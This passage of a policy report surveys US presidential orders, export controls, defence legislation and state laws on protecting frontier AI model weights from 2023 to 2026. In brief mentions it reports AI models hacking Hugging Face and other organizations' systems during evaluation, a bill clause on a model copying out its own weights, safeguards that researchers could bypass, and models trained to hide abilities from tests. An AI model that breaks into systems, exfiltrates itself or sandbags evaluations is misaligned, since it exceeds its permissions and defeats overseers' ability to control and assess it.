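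More than 100 cybersecurity experts and industry leaders, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift an order against foreign nationals using Anthropic's newest models. The order had led Anthropic to disable the models for all customers. According to the Associated Press, the signatories wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They had a reason to play down the danger, because they wanted the models back for their own defensive work. But many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits, so they could compare them from experience. If they were right, restricting Mythos would do little to protect weights, because attackers could use other models.

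In July 2026, OpenAI said that while it was evaluating its models, they hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a large online repository of AI models and tools (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident".

Better attack tools are especially worrying for a defence that relies on many layers of software. If, for illustration, an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through each layer and AI doubles that to 60 percent, the chance of getting through all four of the independent layers that RAND wants at SL4 rises 16-fold, from about 0.8 percent to 13 percent. With the eight layers of SL5, it rises 256-fold, from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 60. Eight layers are still much safer than four, but they lose more of their original advantage if AI weakens all of them at once. Real layers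 may also fail together for other reasons, such as a flaw in software they share.

Defenders can use the same models, and a developer has the advantage of being able to search its own source code for flaws before an intruder sees it, and again after every change. It then has to fix what it finds, which may mean waiting for a supplier or shutting down a system that researchers need. An attacker needs only one usable path through the flaws that remain. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more therefore depends partly on who gets the better models first and partly on how quickly developers can fix flaws.

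Some of RAND's measures, such as guards and hardware limits on outgoing data, depend less on flawless software. Developers have more reason to invest in them as AI makes software flaws easier to find, but they also have to check the device that limits outgoing data for flaws.

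## What US presidents have ordered, from 2023 to 2026

Developers choose how well to protect their model weights, and outsiders can rarely check what they have done. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both tried to influence that choice, with measures ranging from voluntary commitments to export controls. Biden's measures dealt with weights more directly, while Trump's give the intelligence agencies a larger role. Neither president has enforced a minimum security standard for weights that a company keeps in the United States.

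Executive orders and presidential memoranda are instructions to federal agencies. A president can impose a duty on a private company only by using a power that Congress has already granted, such as control over exports. Several of the measures below therefore bind only the government, even where they concern private companies' security.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | Due | Outcome |
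|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, July 2023 | Nobody by law | Protection for unreleased weights | No date | No formal end |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models | Reports on how they protect weights | From January 2024 | Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Federal agencies | Work against foreign intelligence threats to AI | First tasks by January 2025 | Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 |
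| Export rule, January 2025 | Exporters of advanced closed weights | Licenses, and security conditions for storage abroad | 15 May 2025 | Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
| Order on AI sites, January 2025 | Agencies, and companies leasing federal land | Security measures at the sites | Operation by the end of 2027 | Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody by law | Standards for government data centers, help for developers | No date | Later orders took up parts of it |
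| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies | A voluntary testing framework | 1 August 2026 | The White House reported it complete but kept it secret |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Federal agencies | Plans for secure computing sites, partnerships with willing companies | 3 September and 3 October 2026 | No results apparent in public by early December |
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | Anthropic | A license before foreigners could use two models | At once | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

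### From promises to a reporting duty

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, limit access to staff who needed it for their jobs, and run programs to detect insider threats. Each company had to protect the weights only as well as it protected its own most valuable trade secrets, so a company with poor security could keep the promise while spending little. No official inspected the results, and a company that broke the promise faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

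Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly five times the public estimates for GPT-4, to tell the Commerce Department who held the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The requirement took effect in January 2024.

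A developer could comply with this order by accurately reporting that its security was weak. But the reports would have let officials compare developers' defences, which is hard for anyone outside the companies to do. Commerce proposed a regular reporting schedule in September 2024 but did not finish the rule before Biden left office. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, just under a year after the reporting duty began. The Congressional Research Service identifies the rescinding order as Executive Order 14148.

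### A memorandum about foreign spies

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which made it government policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services. The memorandum says that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose the fruits of AI innovation" (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024, in the AGORA database of AI policies). It also introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for things that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use powerful AI. A trained model's weights are the clearest example.

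In the memorandum, Biden gave National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review whether US intelligence agencies were paying enough attention to threats against the AI industry. The intelligence office had 180 days to list the points in the AI supply chain that foreigners could most plausibly disrupt or compromise. Biden also directed the committee that reviews foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or critical technical artifacts such as model weights.

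Companies had no duties under this part of NSM-25. The government would offer them "appropriate" assistance where necessary, but there was no standard to aim for. The 90-day deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office, and the 180-day deadline in April. Trump left the memorandum formally in place for more than sixteen months, but outsiders can't tell how much of it agencies carried out, partly because some instructions were in a classified annex.

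### An export rule that Commerce never enforced

In the last week of Biden's term, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, it also added a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Dual-use models have both civilian and military uses.

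A developer would have needed a license to send controlled weights abroad or to transfer them within another country. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the threshold was 10²⁶ training calculations, but that the rule left out open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. It adds that companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could use an exception to export controlled weights without a license, except to countries under an arms embargo. BIS also intended the weights of the most advanced American models to be stored abroad only under strict security conditions.

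The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one would have narrowed the rule as open models improved. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, a typical closed model would have become exempt about four months after its release. If Moonshot is right that its open-weight Kimi K3 matches Claude Fable 5, publishing K3 would have exempted the weights of every weaker American model.

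An export rule does little to stop theft, because thieves don't apply for licenses. This rule's value for weight security lay mainly in its storage conditions, which could have made companies improve their defences at foreign sites. But those conditions did not apply to American data centers, where spies could try to steal the same weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule and would replace it. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditing agency, Commerce called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

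Replacing the rule was slow. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026, and the office announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The original rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when GAO issued its decision on 12 May. GAO concluded that the announcement that the rule would not be enforced was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* reports that BIS planned to formally rescind the original rule by 30 September, the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

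For at least sixteen months, a published federal control covered model weights trained with very large amounts of computing power, but no company had to obey it during that time.

### Federal land in exchange for security

On 14 January 2025, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, directing the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land where companies could build very large AI data centers. Companies that leased the land would have had to pay for construction, supply new clean power and take security measures. This was the closest either president has come to what the Institute for Progress proposed two months later, which was to give developers faster access to land and electricity if they protected their models better.

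Biden's order would have bound only the companies that accepted its offer, and it had no effect on weights at existing private sites. Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025). His administration kept the idea of building data centers on federal land but dropped the terms Biden had offered companies.

### What the AI Action Plan asks for

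Trump released the AI Action Plan on the same day. It lists recommended actions for agencies, and its security items have no deadlines or penalties. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text, which includes three items directly about weight security.

Advocates of weight security often cite the plan's item headed "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". The plan's rationale is that AI is well suited to processing raw intelligence, and agencies will probably use it with some of their most sensitive data. The data centers where they run these models therefore "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is close to RAND's description of the attackers an SL5 system should withstand, although the plan does not use RAND's levels.

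The item recommends creating new technical standards for high-security AI data centers and speeding up agencies' adoption of classified computing environments that can run AI securely at scale. The Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, would lead the work on standards together with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centers.

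These data centers would be for government use, protecting classified data and the copies of models that agencies run there. Developers would still train their models and keep the weights in their own buildings, where a spy could try to steal them instead. Companies might benefit indirectly if they adopted the same standards, or if suppliers developed secure chips for the government and then sold them more widely. The plan does not require companies to do either.

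A separate item, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", calls on the government to address security risks to American AI "companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems" while balancing the spread of the technology against national security. Its only recommended action is for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers so that the private sector can protect its innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The item covers model weights without mentioning them, sets no security standard, and leaves the protection to the companies.

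The plan also encourages developers to publish weights. It says open models help start-ups avoid dependence on one supplier, let organizations use AI on data they can't send to an outside company, and give academics the access their research needs. It also says there is "geostrategic value" in making American open models the standard in business and research worldwide. The plan leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" but says the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Most of the recommended actions concern cheaper access to computing and shared research resources. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, would also encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

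These aims are compatible as long as the developer decides which weights to publish. They are harder to reconcile when a model is good enough at hacking to worry the government, because the plan has no test for when a developer should keep such a model closed.

The administration has acted on parts of the plan. In May 2026, CAISI reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that officials had renegotiated earlier voluntary agreements to support the plan, and that testing would take place in classified environments. The same month, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Both steps bring frontier models and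 the security agencies closer together, but neither involves measuring how well a company guards its weights. Michael Kratsios's April 2026 memorandum dealt with distillation, not weight theft.

### A voluntary test for models that can hack

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, responds mainly to models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lists protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries among the order's aims, but the order's detailed instructions are mostly about hardening government networks, helping operators of critical infrastructure and testing new models.

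A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies test the model's hacking abilities on classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up this testing system.

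These measures are voluntary for developers, and Trump added that nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes this as a retreat after the administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models.

The order does require the government to apply confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual property protections to the models it receives. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, officials are likely to settle the details, including safeguards for weights, while implementing the order. How much these protections matter for weights depends on whether "access" means receiving a copy, which the government would have to guard, or querying the model on the company's own servers, where the weights would stay. The Congressional Research Service warns that even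 gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

A covered frontier model is the sort of model a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal. The NSA's decision that a model is covered could therefore have triggered security requirements for the developer, much as RAND's hypothetical regulations impose stricter duties above a computing threshold. Trump's order attaches no such requirements to the decision, so a developer that learns from the NSA that its model is unusually dangerous can keep storing the weights as it did before.

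On 3 August, PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the administration had completed the framework. The next day, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies came to Washington to review what Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described as the current draft. Forlini was unsure whether the text was final. By 12 August, the White House was saying that it had finished the framework, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

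The administration has kept the framework secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Hiding the tests themselves may be reasonable, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. That is a weaker reason to hide even an outline of the security the government promises for other companies' weights.

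In late August, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to every model and was talking to leading developers. He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. The White House had by then told developers that the program would not include open-weight models. Early testing is arguably most useful for those models, because a developer can't undo their publication.

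### Eighteen days of binding controls

On 12 June 2026, ten days after signing a voluntary order, the administration imposed a compulsory one on Anthropic alone. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign person could access the company's Mythos and Fable models, even a foreign employee working in the United States. Anthropic said it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

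Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to another American company, which had warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. The government was therefore worried about what people could do with access to the models, a problem that better protection of the weights would not have solved.

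The letter rested on two existing powers. One lets Commerce place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a license where an export might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Mayer Brown considers this use of the powers novel. The 2025 rule had controlled weights, but the letter treated the models themselves as controlled technology and remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had issued opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

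On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either family of models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

For two weeks, the government restricted, by nationality, which of a developer's employees could use a frontier model, regardless of whether they had passed a background check or could copy the weights. It got two models taken off the market almost at once with a letter, though it had never enforced a general rule on weights that gave companies four months to prepare. Some NSA staff temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 as a result.

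### Help for willing companies

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, comes closest to the government help that Nevo and other advocates of weight security had requested. It is mainly meant to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, but two provisions deal directly with secure facilities and the defences of private developers.

Section 4(b) of the White House memorandum gave the president's science adviser and the budget director 90 days, until 3 September, to produce a roadmap for the national security agencies' access to advanced computing. The roadmap should include a test range for national security uses and "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements" that can support future AI systems at scale. Trump did not define "appropriate", and he made the facilities depend on funding from Congress. The section follows up on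 the Action Plan's item on high-security data centers and, like that item, covers facilities only for government agencies.

Section 4(c) concerns the companies' own security. By 3 October, the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director, acting through its AI Security Center, were to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The section suggests these forms of help:

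- sharing intelligence about threats
- attacking systems together to find weaknesses
- helping to vet staff
- security research that companies can't undertake alone
- improving the physical and digital security of data centers
- technical support like that for defence contractors

Much of this is help that only a government can give. But the section only says that partnerships "may include" these activities. An agency could satisfy it with occasional briefings, and a company could decline to take part.

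The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows temporary exceptions, including for sharing threat intelligence. Anthropic's weights are among those a foreign state would most want, so the dispute could make them harder to protect. The NSA made its own arrangements with the company and, according to Defense One, was already experimenting with Mythos.

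NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. For some missions, the simplest way to do this may be to run a separate copy of the weights in a government facility. RAND advised developers to keep weights in as few places as possible, so such copies would need the strong facilities that section 4(b) describes.

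### What agencies had delivered by December 2026

NSPM-11 also gave agencies two other tasks that matter for weights. They had until 3 September to issue a classified annex on sensitive national security matters, and until 3 October to write a joint strategy setting baseline security practices for AI used in national security. As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have announced that the roadmap, the annex or the strategy was finished, or to have named any company as a partner under section 4(c).

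That is weak evidence that agencies missed the deadlines. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish the roadmap, and even the date of an annex can be secret. Only the strategy is clearly meant for publication, and the White House review that comes first has no deadline. Companies might also prefer not to disclose that the NSA is testing their defences.

Some related work is publicly known. By August, the NSA was discussing access to models with their developers, and in September it joined CISA and the FBI in publishing the advisory on Chinese distillation. The advisory is a form of threat intelligence, but it went to everyone and did not concern stolen weights. The secure facilities are a larger undertaking. A roadmap costs little to write, but Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars.

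By the end of the year, the government's influence over developers had grown beyond what these documents describe. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and use it.

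Officials who trusted the companies' defences would have had less reason to worry about theft. Pausing research is a crude form of security because it leaves no new results to steal. A pause is much faster than building an SL5 facility, but it does much more harm to the research.

VandeHei compares the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Constantin (2026) reports in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Executive Order 14409 gives it no authority to force companies to accept this. The companies may have agreed, or they may have feared a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The analysis in Mondaq had predicted that the voluntary framework might become nearly mandatory in practice, because companies that refused to take part could face national security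 scrutiny and reputational damage. Similar pressure could lead a company to improve its weight security, but without a published standard, outsiders would not know what officials had asked for or whether the company had done it.

### What outlasted the change of president

Trump's officials criticized NSM-25 for imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single suppliers, but they did not reject its view that foreign states want to steal American AI and that the government should help companies stop them. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 describes that help in more detail than NSM-25 did.

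The NSA's role also continued under Trump and grew. Biden had told its AI Security Center to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The agency's director now decides which models are capable enough to count as covered frontier models. Voluntary testing through NIST also continued after its AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in emphasis from safety, such as making AI act according to human values, towards security against outside threats. Weight security fits both approaches, which may help explain why it lasted longer than much of Biden's AI policy.

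The reporting duty ended in January 2025, and no presidential order since then has required developers in general to tell the government how they protect their weights. Officials can learn about a company's defences if it volunteers the information or joins a partnership, but companies with the weakest defences may be the least willing to do either.

No president has made a company reach SL3, SL4 or any comparable standard for weights stored in the United States. The binding rules required companies to report their defences or restricted who could receive their technology. A mandatory standard would need a suitable legal power, and it would have to stay in force long enough to justify the work of complying. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, and Biden's order on AI sites lasted about six months. The SL5 Task Force expects companies to negotiate the features of secure chips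 with manufacturers years in advance, so a developer that started work to satisfy one president's order could easily still be waiting for the hardware when another president revoked it.

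## What Congress and the states have enacted and proposed

An act of Congress stays in force when the presidency changes hands, so it could impose a lasting requirement on developers, which presidential orders have not done. Congress has enacted two provisions aimed at the theft of AI models, both in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to set security requirements for companies that supply it with AI, and Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance. Neither section requires anything of developers that do no business with the Pentagon.

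The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defence policy. Congress treats it as a bill that has to pass, so members attach measures that might fail on their own. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, many meant to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI.

### What section 1513 requires

The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 26–1 in July 2025 for a defence bill that included a security framework for AI bought by the Pentagon, according to Mondaq's *AI implications in Senate and House committees versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. The final text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the secretary of defense to develop such a framework and then make contractors follow it.

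The framework covers any AI system that the Pentagon acquires, along with everything involved in developing and deploying it. Congress listed source code, "numerical parameters (including model weights)", training data, evaluation software, and details of the methods used, so the law covers algorithmic insights as well as weights. It applies to any company, including cloud providers, that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon.

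The framework must cover theft and accidental exposure, tampering, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, monitoring and incident reporting. It must also cover insider threats, but there the text mentions only the Pentagon's own workforce, and most of the people who could copy a frontier model's weights work for the developer. The Pentagon can still include the developer's staff, because Congress asked for "all relevant aspects" of security and made the list a minimum.

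Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk that theft of the system, or tampering with it, would create. The Pentagon must prioritize the most capable systems, those of most interest to attackers. For these, the strictest requirements must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government systems that hold classified information, support intelligence work, command forces or control weapons.

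Congress did not use RAND's levels, and the comparison with national security systems doesn't show which level it meant. Those systems range from ordinary classified networks to the ones that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The top tier could come close to SL5 if the Pentagon models it on the most sensitive systems, but it could be much weaker if the model is an ordinary classified network.

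Two other clauses could weaken the requirements. One requires the Pentagon to build on existing frameworks as far as feasible, including NIST's security publications and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' defences. The Institute for Progress considers existing federal standards too weak against the most sophisticated attackers. The other clause requires the secretary to weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefits of greater security. RAND expects severe productivity losses at SL4 and above, so an official could cite this clause to justify stopping at something like SL3.

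Basumallik and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon will favor speed. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. They advise Congress to check that the Pentagon takes the risks of theft and tampering seriously when it weighs them.

The framework will bind contractors only after the Pentagon amends its purchasing rules, or takes "other similar action", and then puts the requirements into contracts. Congress set no deadline for the framework or the rule change. It asked only for an implementation plan with its own timetable, and for a status update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon sent the update. The law does not require it to publish one, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence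 that it didn't.

A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon the same 180 days to adopt a policy for its own security against threats such as model extraction, data leaks and supply chain attacks. It also required the department to report to the armed services committees on its current practices by 31 August. These requirements matter for any copies of commercial models' weights that the Pentagon keeps on its networks.

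### With and without a Pentagon contract

Suppose a developer supplies one model to the Pentagon while testing a stronger one that it has not released or sold. Once the Pentagon puts the requirements into the contract, the developer would have to protect the first model's weights, potentially including copies in its own data centers, because the definition extends to components used in development. The requirements would not cover the stronger model's weights until the Pentagon acquired that model, but they would cover any code and methods that the two models shared.

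The law therefore covers the most valuable target last. The developer might keep both sets of weights on the same protected systems, since running two security regimes is awkward. But Congress told the Pentagon to tailor its requirements narrowly to the technology a contractor handles, so officials could not easily require it to do so.

Developers without a Pentagon contract could store their weights as before, and some might decide that a contract isn't worth the trouble. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That maximum is less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The money therefore gives the Pentagon limited leverage, though losing a contract could still hurt a company's reputation or its relations with the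 government.

Section 1513's coverage is hardest to determine for Anthropic. The Pentagon left the company out of the May 2026 agreements on classified networks, but the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, has been experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos model. Section 1513 applies to systems acquired by any "element of the Department" and to agreements other than contracts, so Anthropic might be covered through the NSA even while its dispute with the rest of the Pentagon continues. That depends on terms neither side has published, including whether the NSA has acquired the model or is only testing it.

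### The NSA's guidance and the abandoned playbook

Section 6601, in the part of the act that authorizes intelligence activities, directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage. Developers are not required to follow the guidance.

Members of Congress had proposed an "AI security playbook". One version was in S. 3202, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan Senate bill. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, it would have required the NSA's AI Security Center to set out the risks in model development, training environments and the AI supply chain. PYMNTS reported that the playbook would also have had to include procedures to protect model weights, control network access and reduce insider threats. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, backed the bill and argued that it would prepare the NSA to spot attacks early.

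According to congress.wiki's summary of the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, unclassified advice would help smaller organizations in particular, but some would not see the classified details. Those details matter most for defence against states, because general security advice already exists but companies lack knowledge of how foreign agencies operate.

A House version went further. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, introduced H.R. 5167, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), in September 2025. The committee sent it to the full House in late November, less than three weeks before Trump signed the defence act. Section 411 would have required the playbook to identify which levels of security need substantial government involvement. It would also have required the playbook to describe a hypothetical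 project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including how to protect the weights, vet staff and counter espionage. The bill stated that this part of the playbook authorized no regulation.

Officials would have visited developers' sites, interviewed experts and reviewed companies' security policies. They would also have worked with a federally funded research center that had studied how to secure AI models from nation-states, a description that fits RAND. A final report was due within a year and had to include a public version.

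The bill defined "technology theft" to include the unauthorized acquisition or replication of models, weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights" by any means, including the "exploitation of public interfaces". Distillation through fraudulent accounts would arguably count. An NSA playbook based on this definition would have had to address three of the ways a rival can catch up, while most of RAND's 2024 advice addressed one.

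It is unclear whether the AI Security Center has issued its guidance under section 6601. The NSA's September 2026 advisory on distillation does not replace that guidance, because a developer could follow all of the advisory and still store its weights insecurely.

### Plans in California, deadlines in New York

State law applies to developers whether or not they work for the Pentagon. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety plan that explains how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

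SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A company could comply by describing and maintaining defences that would stop only opportunistic hackers. But a company that promised SL3 and delivered only SL2 would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes SB 53 somewhat stronger than developers' voluntary policies.

Californian developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. Unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. The theft US officials worry about most, an intelligence service quietly copying a model, would injure nobody, at least at first, so this part of the law would not require the developer to report it.

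The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated the theft or escape of weights as a reportable incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

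Neither state has counterintelligence agencies that could tell a developer whether a foreign service is trying to break in. State officials can punish a developer for breaking a promise, but they would struggle to judge whether its plan was good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. A federal law could also override both acts. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would temporarily override state laws regulating AI models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Federal law would instead require developers to publish their security procedures, and independent organizations overseen by the Commerce Department would audit them. The audits would address a weakness in California's approach, under which outsiders must take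 much of a published plan on trust.

### What former officials told Congress

On 21 July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the 11 September attacks. Former officials from three administrations agreed that the government was doing too little to protect AI companies from spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms.

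Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said that counterintelligence now has to cover many more private companies. He also criticized the Trump administration for easing limits on chip exports to China, which he considered a large American advantage. Seth Jones, a former Special Operations Command official, said that many states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

The hearing showed broad agreement among people who have previously seen classified evidence, but it added little to the public record of thefts. Defense One's account includes no example of stolen weights, only earlier thefts of data on military aircraft and the accusations of distillation. Toner's Senate testimony in April included no example of stolen weights either.

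Recent presidential orders on quantum computing gave the FBI and the intelligence agencies a dedicated role in protecting research from foreign spies. Defense One points out that the White House has not created an equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI, though it has told agencies to help companies.

Two weeks later, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, raised another gap in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems, Banks wrote that unreleased models might fall outside existing oversight. His office (2026) said the letter urged the administration to strengthen the security of such models and protect them from theft by China.

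### Bills that would make companies report thefts

No general federal rule written for AI requires a developer to tell the government if it discovers that someone has copied its weights. Several proposals from 2026 would require at least some companies to do so, but none of those in the table had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would require for weights | Last known stage |
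|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Suppliers of frontier models to the Pentagon | Reports of theft or attempted theft within 72 hours | Sent to a Senate committee on 2 June |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | AI contractors with Pentagon deals of $100 million or more | Reports on who has access, and of theft within 72 hours | Proposed in the Senate by October |
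| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Providers of frontier models | A copy for the NSA 21 days before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Unauthorized access counts as a critical safety incident | A House member sought a committee vote in September |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers | Published security procedures and outside audits | Draft released in June |

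Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Much of it concerns autonomous weapons and surveillance, but section 5 would add a reporting clause to the Pentagon's contracts for frontier models. Starting 30 days after enactment, new contracts would include the clause, and the Pentagon would have 90 days to add it to existing ones.

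A contractor would have to report theft, unauthorized access or exfiltration of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The same deadline would apply to credible evidence of an attempt, and to any attempt by a model to copy out its own weights. The contractor would have seven days to report newly discovered vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour. The Pentagon would pass each report to the NSA's AI Security Center, Cyber Command and others. It would also notify the armed services committees within another seven days, so Congress would learn of a theft at most ten days after the company did.

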